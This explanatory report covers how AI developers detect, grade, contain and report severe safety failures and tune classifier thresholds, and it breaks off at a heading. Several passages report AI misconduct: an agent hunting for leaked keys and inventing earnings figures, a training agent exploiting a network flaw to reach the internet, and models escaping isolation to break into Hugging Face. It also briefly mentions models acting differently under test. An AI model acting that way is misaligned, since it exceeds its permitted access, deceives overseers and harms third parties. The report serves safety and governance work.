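# Incident Response After a Severe Safety Failure in a Deployed AI System

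## What a severe-harm miss is and where it can occur

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, use several safeguards against serious harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that searches conversations for signs of danger, have people check what the software finds, and write rules for when to close an account or call the police. A severe-harm miss is a case that these safeguards should have stopped or escalated but did not, and that led or could have led to death, serious injury or comparable damage. Incident response after a miss consists of limiting the harm, finding out why the safeguards failed, repairing them, and making sure that staff will notice if the failure recurs.

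The definition includes cases in which nobody got hurt. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) also use "incident" to cover both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused it. They distinguish both from an "issue", a flaw that could cause harm in circumstances that have not yet occurred. If a chatbot would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who phrased the request as a poem, that is an issue. If somebody obtains the instructions that way but doesn't build a bomb, that is a near miss, and the developer can learn nearly as much about its safeguards from it as from a bombing. Usage varies, though, and Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

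They also hold that severe incidents are inevitable over time, based on normal accident theory, a body of work on industrial disasters according to which complex systems eventually fail badly. The theory doesn't give a rate of failure. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives more specific reasons why dangers might get past the tests that developers run before release. The testing methods are still new. Some problems appear only when a model interacts with other software or a determined misuser, and a model might behave well during a test because it has worked out that it is being tested. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its public release.

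### One conversation, followed through the safeguards

A ChatGPT user might ask about past attacks on schools and, over some weeks, focus increasingly on one building and one kind of weapon. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on April 28, 2026, describes what should happen to such a conversation.

The first place a miss can occur is the model itself. OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, and to answer neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail. The user's early questions are neutral, and the company concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses "can be subtle", so the model may answer a question it should have refused. Even a correct refusal only withholds help, and the company may never learn that it happened.

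OpenAI also runs automatic detection, using classifiers (models that score how likely a conversation, output or account is to be harmful), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares content with digital fingerprints of known material. These tools can miss a danger that appears only in the pattern across a long conversation or several conversations, because each message may look harmless on its own. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and reports that it has improved how ChatGPT recognises such patterns.

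If the software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding context and the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. A case that is wrongly dismissed usually gets no further review. Reviewers also have limited access to user information, to protect privacy, so they may not see a fact that would have changed their decision.

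The next layer is action on the account. OpenAI can disable it, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. This layer fails if the person comes back under another name. A successful ban also has a drawback, since the company can no longer see what the person is planning.

The last layer is referral, a report to the police or another authority. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A miss occurs at this layer when investigators decide that a dangerous user does not meet that standard.

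Developers call an arrangement like this defence in depth. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on an OpenAI document, the company restated the principle in November 2026, saying that when one layer breaks, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene. This describes refusals and detection fairly well, because a classifier can flag a conversation whether or not the model refused. It describes the later stages less well, because each depends on the one before. Reviewers mostly see what the software flags, and investigators mostly see what reviewers pass on. In a hypothetical case where detection flags 90% of dangerous conversations, reviewers recognise 90% of those, and investigators refer 90% of what reaches them, the police hear of only about 73% of the dangerous conversations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).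 Complaints from other users, worried employees and journalists can bypass these stages, but a company cannot count on them.

### Four kinds of miss

To decide what to fix, the company needs to know both which layer failed to catch the case and what kind of failure occurred there. There are four possible kinds, and they require quite different work.

The model may misbehave by giving an answer that its training should have ruled out or, when it works as an agent with tools, by doing something nobody asked for. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that could not retrieve some company earnings data. It searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made up the figures. The incident as described involves no user with bad intentions, so a classifier that looks for such users would have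 had nothing to detect. Fixing this kind of failure means retraining the model, going back to an earlier version, or restricting what it can reach.

The classifier may score a harmful case too low. Engineers can then train it on more examples of that type, run it on whole conversations instead of single messages, or lower the score that triggers action.

Some misses occur after the software has correctly flagged a case, when a reviewer wrongly closes it or a manager wrongly overrules a reviewer who wanted to escalate. Making the classifier act on weaker evidence, the most obvious remedy after a disaster, does not help here because someone had already seen the case. It can even do damage, because reviewers with more flags have less time for each. Better information on the reviewer's screen, training, a second reader for hard cases, or a way for junior staff to appeal a manager's decision to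 someone more senior may help.

A miss can also occur when everyone follows the rule but the rule does not cover the case. If a company's policy is to call the police only when a user has named a target, a means and a time, a careful reviewer will miss a dangerous user who has named only two of them. OpenAI describes its referral criteria as flexible because a user can be dangerous without ever spelling out all three. Fixing this kind of gap requires a new rule, and then a second look at the cases that staff closed under the old one.

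Rule gaps and errors of judgement are easy to confuse after the fact, when a bad outcome makes earlier decisions look foolish. Investigators can help tell them apart by giving the same file and written rule to several other trained reviewers who do not know what happened. If most of them also close the case, the rule is more likely at fault. The missed referral before the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, raises the question of whether the rule or the reviewers' judgement failed. One incident can also contain several kinds of miss, as when a model gives dangerous advice and the classifier then scores the exchange as harmless.

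### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Much of the argument after an incident is about a safeguard's threshold, the point at which it acts. At a supermarket self-checkout, for example, a scale compares the weight of the shopping bag with the weight of the goods scanned, and calls a clerk if the difference reaches a set number of grams. If 10 out of 1,000 shoppers have an unpaid item in the bag, the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful before any screening, is 1%.

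| | Threshold at 50 grams | Threshold at 20 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers with an unpaid item whom the scale catches | 8 | 9 |
| Shoppers with an unpaid item whom it lets through (false negatives, or misses) | 2 | 1 |
| Honest shoppers whom it stops (false positives) | 40 | 171 |
| Sensitivity: share of the 10 harmful cases caught | 80% | 90% |
| Precision: share of all alarms that are correct | 8 of 48, about 17% | 9 of 180, or 5% |

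Lowering the threshold from 50 grams to 20 made the scale stricter. Lowering a classifier's threshold also makes it stricter, because it then acts on lower scores, which are weaker evidence. "Lowering the threshold" and "tightening the threshold" therefore describe the same change, though the first sounds like a relaxation. In the supermarket, the change caught one more shopper with an unpaid item and sent the clerk to 132 more people. Precision is poor at both settings mainly because honest shoppers outnumber the others 99 to 1. Among chatbot users, people about to commit violence are far rarer than one in a hundred.

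Developers' safety documents also use "threshold" to mean a level of ability, such as skill at hacking, at which a model needs stronger protection. A company's model can cross this kind of threshold without any change in when safeguards act.

### The response cycle

The usual order of an incident response comes from computer security. O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote an early version for the most capable AI models, based on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's incident-handling guide. Their version has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Splitting the later stages gives six steps: prepare, detect, contain, investigate, repair, and follow up.

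Most of the hard decisions are made during preparation. The developer considers how harm could occur, then decides which events will trigger a response and who may order one. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. This triggers an emergency meeting, after which the developer limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older one until engineers have fixed the problem. Some responses have to be automatic, since blocking a recipe for a pathogen is pointless once the user has read it. For others, O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which let any worker on the line halt production.

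The company detects incidents through monitoring software, users' reports and the press. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless events that the software correctly flagged (such as an authorised security test) and false alarms. Too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people stop taking alerts seriously. Once staff confirm a real incident, they contain it with measures ranging from blocking one user to shutting down the model. The company then looks for the root cause, repairs the fault, tests the repair, restores service and uses what it has learned to revise its triggers.

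An episode at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long each step took, though the model was still in training. As 日本時事新聞 reports, an agent that was supposed to have no internet connection found a flaw in the network's address system and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the task two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers. Nearly all of the delay came between the person's first look and the decision to stop, which is the interval that preparation is supposed to shorten.

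The cycle needs some adjustment before it fits a severe-harm miss. O'Brien and colleagues were considering catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths and models that the developer still controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can no longer withdraw them. A single death after an ambiguous conversation is rarely as clear a trigger for a response as a designed pathogen. Security teams can usually contain an incident by shutting out the intruder, but when the failure was a reviewer's decision or a gap in a written rule, blocking the user leaves the fault in place to affect the next similar case.

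### What developers have promised

A review of the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that all three lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had only promised to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios", and the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used that phrase. The company replaced that text in February 2026 and has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 8, remains a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk.

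OpenAI has since published more in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote partly to meet Californian and European law. The framework summarises an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which staff judge whether an event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity, contain it, and determine its root cause, scope and impact. They then make longer-term repairs and finally check whether the law requires a report. The framework as a whole addresses severe harms, including events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but OpenAI describes the response plan as broader in scope, so a miss with a single victim could fall under it. The summary contains no severity scale or time limit for containment. It also leaves the review afterwards optional: the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". That is a weak promise for a severe-harm miss, because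 the retrospective is where a company would work out which of its layers failed and why.

OpenAI made further commitments after July 2026, when its models escaped their isolation during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI set out a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can propose a case, and that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases that involve other parties take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees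 can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to publish. In November, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company added that it investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not harm resulted, and discloses it where possible and appropriate.

The November commitment is the broadest because it includes near misses, but it lets OpenAI judge what is appropriate to disclose. The publication targets are firmer but narrower, since they apply to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers the conduct of models. That framework does not cover a conversation that a reviewer closed too early or a user whom the referral rule missed. For such cases, the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions only the deadlines that come with a duty to report to the authorities.

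## Grading, containing and reporting the incident in the first days

Suppose a doctor emails an AI company a screenshot and says that a patient nearly died after taking a drug dose that its chatbot had recommended. The company has to confirm the event, grade its severity, put one person in command, save the evidence, contain the harm and notify whoever needs to know. These steps overlap, so an engineer can copy the logs while a colleague grades the severity. Microsoft's security team, in its published advice on AI incidents, recommends stopping ongoing harm first and investigating in parallel.

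### Confirming the event and grading its severity

Staff confirm the event by finding the conversation in the company's own logs, since anyone can alter a screenshot. They don't need to prove yet that the advice caused the injury, which could take weeks. They also shouldn't dismiss the complaint if the model answers correctly when they ask it the same question, because its answers vary between attempts. If it recommends the dangerous dose 3% of the time, staff would have to ask 99 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

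The severity grade determines how many people drop their other work and how much disruption the company will accept to stop the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, based eight criteria on rules in public health, finance and other fields, and tested them on ten real incidents. An assessor asks whether AI contributed to the incident, whether an exclusion such as military use applies, and whether the incident is on a short list of emergencies that need no proof of harm. The other five criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage in other countries, and near misses that expose a weakness elsewhere. Five of the ten incidents were graded "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard".

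The framework is meant for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and a company would need to change its first criterion before using it. One of the three incidents that Gomez and colleagues discard is OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting. They discard it because the AI was a possible means of detection, not one of the causes. That may be reasonable for a body that coordinates governments, but a company that did the same would exclude the incidents that matter most, those its own safeguards let through. A company should ask instead whether its safeguards, had they worked, would have had a real chance of preventing the harm.

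With that change, a company could use a five-level scale like the one below. The labels for the two highest levels come from Gomez and colleagues.

| Level | What has happened, or credibly could have | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Wrong or offensive output with no prospect of injury | Ordinary repair queue |
| 2. Moderate | Limited harm from which people recover without medical care | A named owner within a day |
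| 3. Serious | An injury or mental-health crisis that needs hospital care | A commander within an hour, containment the same day |
| 4. Severe | A death, a permanent injury, or serious harm to many people | A commander at once, containment within an hour, senior managers and lawyers informed |
| 5. Catastrophic | Many deaths, or a danger that the company can no longer control | As for level 4, with authority to shut down the model |

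The words "or credibly could have" put near misses on the same scale as incidents that caused harm. In one of the ten incidents, security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. In the first hours a company rarely knows whether the potential harm has occurred, so it should grade by the potential harm and lower the grade once the facts allow.

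Several facts should raise the grade before anyone has confirmed harm:

- The model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody has stolen its weights, or the developer has lost control of it. Any of these should go straight to level 4 or above. The World Health Organization's rules work in a similar way, since a country must report a single case of smallpox.
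- The possible harm is irreversible and there is little time to prevent it. This matters particularly when the harm would occur where the developer cannot see it.
- Other cases have the same cause. Staff should then grade them together, as EU rules require banks to do with related computer failures.
- The people at risk are children, or are already ill. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion does more damage to a user with psychosis than to one who is testing it.
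- The same weakness probably exists in other models or products.

The severity of an incident also depends on the subject of the conversation. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* contrasts inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia, two errors that would get the same grade if severity were measured by the number of affected records.

Scales that rate each type of harm separately can underrate incidents that cause several types of harm. Gomez and colleagues found that mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4 in any, although regulators treated them as severe. They also report that both cases passed the severity test once the assessors pooled the individual incidents. This seems inconsistent with the scores and suggests that the assessors relied partly on judgement. A simple remedy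 is to raise an incident to level 4 when it scores 3 in several categories.

The drug case starts at level 3 because the patient needed hospital care. Other users have probably asked the same question, so the case should go to level 4 until staff have searched the logs for similar answers. The commander can then lower the level, with a written reason. Microsoft argues that an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal, so nobody should be penalized for raising an alarm early. This is true of any single alarm, but a team that treats every complaint as level 4 will soon suffer from alert fatigue.

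### One commander and a copy of the evidence

An incident commander makes the decisions and keeps track of who is doing what. Microsoft notes that this person need not be the best technical expert. The commander needs the authority to switch off a feature at any hour without calling a meeting, and needs engineers, lawyers, communications staff and customer support who will answer when called. O'Brien and colleagues add that the plan should name a chain of command for when senior people are unavailable. A commander who has a written list of permitted measures is less likely to repeat OpenAI's delay of September 2026.

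Long incidents require handovers between responders, who may spend days reading graphic or violent material. Microsoft warns that exhaustion damages their judgement as well as their health, and recommends planned rotation and breaks.

One of the commander's first orders should be to preserve the evidence. An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot recommended that dose will need:

- the whole conversation, with times, and any stored memory or retrieved documents that the model used;
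- the exact model version and its settings, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message;
- the version of each classifier that ran, the score it gave and the threshold at the time;
- the reviewer's notes, what the reviewer's screen showed, and the text of the written rule then in force;
- a log of every change that the company makes after the alarm.

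Investigators need a record of the system prompt as well as the model version. If an engineer has edited the prompt since the incident, the same model may now give a different answer, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the complaint was false. They also need the reviewer's notes, because people remember their reasons differently once they know that somebody was hurt.

Much of this material disappears quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident. Good privacy practice makes this worse, because companies keep few logs, delete them early and strip out names. Microsoft concedes that investigators and privacy engineers will both have to compromise. One compromise is to keep detailed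 logs for a short time and let the commander suspend deletion for the accounts involved, with access limited to the response team. The company has to build this in advance, because suspending deletion doesn't recover logs that have already been deleted.

### Containment, from narrow to broad

O'Brien and colleagues listed the containment measures available to a developer that still controls access to its model. The table orders the main ones from narrow to broad. Its speeds are rough estimates and assume that engineers have already built the necessary controls.

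| Measure | Speed | When it fits | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a user | Minutes | One identifiable person causes the harm | The person may return under another name; blocking an internet address can shut out others who share it |
| Cap use | Minutes | The harm grows with the number of outputs | Heavy but legitimate users lose service; each remaining output is as harmful as before |
| Restrict a feature | Minutes to hours | The harm comes from one function, such as image editing or web browsing | Everyone loses the function |
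| Restrict a use | Hours to announce, longer to enforce | The model is unsafe in one setting, such as medical dosing | The developer must know what its customers do with the model |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours | A recent update caused the fault | Old faults return, and customers' software may behave differently |
| Shut down | Minutes to stop, possibly weeks to restore | Narrower measures have failed, or the possible harm is catastrophic | Everyone loses service, including hospitals and emergency services |

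Engineers can also contain a failure by tightening a classifier's threshold, but the drawbacks affect every user whose conversations the classifier scores. Rollback works best when engineers can trace the fault to a particular release, as OpenAI could in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

In the drug case, a ban would be pointless because the patient did nothing wrong. The company can filter out answers that give a dose of that drug, and if the bad advice began with last week's update, it can roll the update back. Microsoft divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, staff block the known bad requests and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they extend the block to variants, which here would include brand names, misspellings and other languages. Repairing the classifier or the model takes days or weeks. A watch period follows each stage because the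 system's answers vary, so one clean test is weak evidence that a fix worked. Microsoft also asks that at least one containment measure be ready to use within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the cause. Lists of blocked words or users are suitable only for the first stage, because people who want the harmful output learn to work around them.

Companies can also combine measures. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that a developer raises its limit on requests per hour, and attackers then use the model's agents to run a destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit again after several months. In their second scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through the developer's filters and obtain instructions for making airborne rabies.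 This time the developer shuts out the approved customers too, because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

Developers have shut down AI systems before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. These decisions were comparatively easy because hardly anyone had had time to build products on either model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will hesitate more once many businesses depend on a system.

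#### The Grok images

In January 2026, xAI limited image generation in its chatbot Grok after thousands of users, acting without coordination, had used it to make sexualised images of people who had not consented, including minors. Gomez and colleagues put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, a day's delay would mean about 160,000 more images, so the narrowest measures were unlikely to work. Banning users one at a time is too slow when thousands of people take part and each needs only a few requests.

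Blocking the generator from turning photographs of real people into sexual images fits the harm much better than capping use or limiting the function to paying customers. A cap would have reduced the number of images, but each remaining image would still have had a victim. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify and deters casual misuse, but it leaves the harmful function available to anyone who pays. Legitimate users lose little from a block, though the filter will also stop some harmless edits. The block has to cover every website, app and programming interface that gives access to the generator, or users will move to one that still works.

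The peak rate is a baseline for judging xAI's limits, but it does not show whether they worked. That would require hourly counts of such images across all of xAI's products after each step, as well as attempts by outside testers to get around the new restrictions. The count on one product could fall because users had moved to another, and total requests could fall because public attention had faded.

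### Protecting evidence and customers during containment

Fast containment can destroy evidence that investigators need. A rollback may replace the only running copy of the faulty version, a ban may start the automatic deletion of an account's data, and changing a threshold may overwrite the old value. Blocking an attacker also reveals that the company has noticed, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes watch an intruder for a while to learn who they are and what they want. Waiting is hard to justify when the intruder's next step might injure someone.

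The best way to protect evidence is a prepared script that saves the versions, settings and logs within minutes, so that the commander doesn't have to delay containment to preserve them. Engineers can also keep a sealed copy of the faulty version running that investigators can query but the public can't reach. When they have a choice, they should contain the harm with a switch or filter outside the model and leave the model unchanged for now. If saving the evidence would take hours and people are in danger, containment has to come first.

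The EU's AI Act adds a constraint for high-risk systems, the category of AI it regulates most heavily. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it conducts any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this broadly, listing software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. A rollback or a new threshold could easily qualify. The provider can avoid breaching the rule by telling the authority what it plans to change before changing it, since the law allows the first report to be incomplete.

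Withdrawing a model to contain an incident can also break systems that other organizations have built on it, such as a company's customer service or a hospital's patient intake. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with these customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should permit emergency restrictions, and the developer should contact safety-critical customers first. Fallbacks also need testing, because a hospital that replaced its receptionists with a chatbot may no longer have staff who can take over.

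### Which events start a legal clock

OpenAI's response plan puts the check for legal reporting duties last, but it has to come much earlier because some deadlines expire within days. Four sets of rules matter most for developers of advanced models in the United States and the EU.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Would a missed threat of violence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Almost never |
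| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Deciding that such an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Almost never |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes if the model contributed to the harm, otherwise doubtful |
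| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually not, because a general chatbot is rarely a high-risk system |

#### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As of January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or bodily injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, and death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The fourth, the only one that does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside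 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only single incidents in which the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder.

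A case in which a man plans a shooting in conversation with a chatbot and then kills five people meets none of these conditions. Nobody tampered with the weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. Even with 60 victims, the case would fall outside the definition, because the man used an ordinary weapon and committed the crime himself. The drug case also falls outside the definition.

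California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to disclose a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A credible threat of violence in a chat log is not by itself a critical safety incident, so the rule does not require the developer to warn the police about every dangerous user. Any duty to warn would have to come from another law or from the company's own rules.

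The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions, so it excludes the same cases. The important difference is when the reporting period starts. The Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

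#### The EU code of practice and the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. In the European Commission's text, the deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, is enough to require a report. In the drug case, the company would have to report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

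Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the first one can be short. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report covers the dates, the victims and harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendation to the authorities. The root-cause analysis and any related near misses can follow later. The company updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks, files a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keeps the records for at least five years.

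Whether a missed threat of violence counts under the code depends on which part of the system failed. If the model helped the attacker plan, its involvement may have led indirectly to a death, and the ten-day deadline applies. The answer is much less clear if the model refused to help and the company failed to act on what it saw. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 offers an analogy, although it expressly excludes general-purpose models. It treats harm as indirect when an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor then overlooks an illness. A classifier that wrongly rates a dangerous conversation as harmless makes a similar error. The analogy fails if the classifier flagged the conversation correctly and a human reviewer closed it, because then no AI system malfunctioned. A cautious company would report both cases, since the code doesn't require certainty and reporting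 isn't an admission of fault.

Article 73 will matter less for the time being because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems have been postponed. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment to the AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively. In practice, Article 73's deadlines should have little to apply to before the new dates. The duty for general-purpose models is separate from these postponed rules.

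When no legal deadline applies, as with most missed threats of violence in the United States, the company has to set its own. It could adopt the EU's deadlines of ten days for a death and 15 for a serious injury, and name in advance the person who decides what to disclose and to whom. Outsiders will learn little from legally required reports, because California and New York exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

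## How to decide whether and how far to tighten a threshold

Before tightening a classifier's threshold, engineers should check whether a stricter setting would have caught the missed case. They can do this by running the conversation the response team preserved through the version of the classifier in use at the time and seeing which thresholds would have flagged it.

### Replaying the missed case

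Suppose a company's classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1,000 and flags everything above 900, and managers want to lower the threshold to 850 after a failure. If the conversation involved in the failure scored 870, the new threshold would have caught it. If it scored 300, no workable threshold would have caught it, because many harmless conversations also score above 300, so the engineers have to retrain the classifier or build another. If it scored 940, the classifier had already flagged it at the old threshold, and the failure came later, in human review.

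A new threshold may also flag a conversation too late. A long conversation may score 200 for three weeks and reach 870 only after the last message, when the user already has the dangerous answer. Engineers should therefore replay the conversation message by message and note when the new threshold would have flagged it. They should also reword the conversation in, say, 50 ways and score each version. If the new threshold is 850 and half the versions score below it, it catches this case partly by luck.

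OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, reports that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. The company was tuning its thresholds in response. Tuning thresholds is sensible if the scores were slightly too low, but only a better classifier would help if they were far too low.

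Staff can also replay a case against a written rule. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that under its revised referral criteria it would now report to the police the account it had banned in June 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The company had already found and banned that user, so it needed to change its referral rule. But it is easy to write a rule that catches one known case, and a company has to apply the new rule to a sample of closed cases to learn how many other people it would report to the police.

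Classifiers need a similar check, since a replay doesn't show how many harmless conversations the new threshold would flag. Engineers can run the stricter setting in shadow, where it scores live conversations and records what it would have flagged without affecting users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's newer classifiers this way on a month of real traffic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In an emergency, one day is enough for a decent count, and reviewers can read a random sample of the flags to estimate how many are false.

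### The price of each extra catch

Suppose the company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its tests give these results:

| | Old threshold (900) | Tighter threshold (850) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Share of harmless conversations flagged | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Dangerous conversations caught per day | 80 | 90 |
| Dangerous conversations missed per day | 20 | 10 |
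| False flags per day | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 1.8% |

Tightening the threshold halves the misses but multiplies the false flags by five. It catches ten more cases and adds about 4,000 false flags, or 400 for each extra catch. If the company wants people to check them, it has to find the staff.

The number of false flags for each additional case caught depends heavily on the base rate. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people. If a classifier had the same error rates for a harm that common, tightening it would catch 1,500 more cases in every 10 million, with fewer than three additional false flags for each. A company should therefore set its thresholds separately for each kind of harm, because a stricter setting that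 adds few false flags per case caught for suicide risk may add very many for mass violence.

### How much worse a miss has to be

Whether 400 false flags are too many depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag. Let C_FP be the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a conversation has probability *p* of being dangerous, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

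(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan gave a general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and Ling and Sheng derived the short version above in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008). In one of Elkan's examples, a bank may rationally decline a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

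If the company considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, it should flag any conversation whose probability of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. About 0.25% of the extra flags (ten of 4,010) are dangerous conversations, so tightening is better than leaving the threshold alone. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the cutoff is about 1% and the company should keep the old threshold. The two settings are equally good when a miss is 400 times as bad as a false flag.

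Few people could name such a ratio, but their choices imply one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that knew the figures in the table and kept the old threshold was treating a miss as less than 400 times as bad as a false flag. It is better to discuss that ratio before an incident, because a journalist could work it out afterwards.

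#### Intermediate thresholds

The average of 400 can be misleading, because conversations that score just under the old threshold are usually more dangerous than those that score just above the new one. Suppose a threshold of 880 would catch 87 dangerous conversations a day with 2,000 false flags. Moving from 900 to 880 adds about 143 false flags per extra catch, and moving from 880 to 850 adds 1,000. A company that considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false flag would prefer 850 to 900 if it compared only those two, but 880 is better than either. So engineers should test several thresholds and stop when the next step would add more false flags per extra catch than the company is willing to accept.

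#### What to count as a cost

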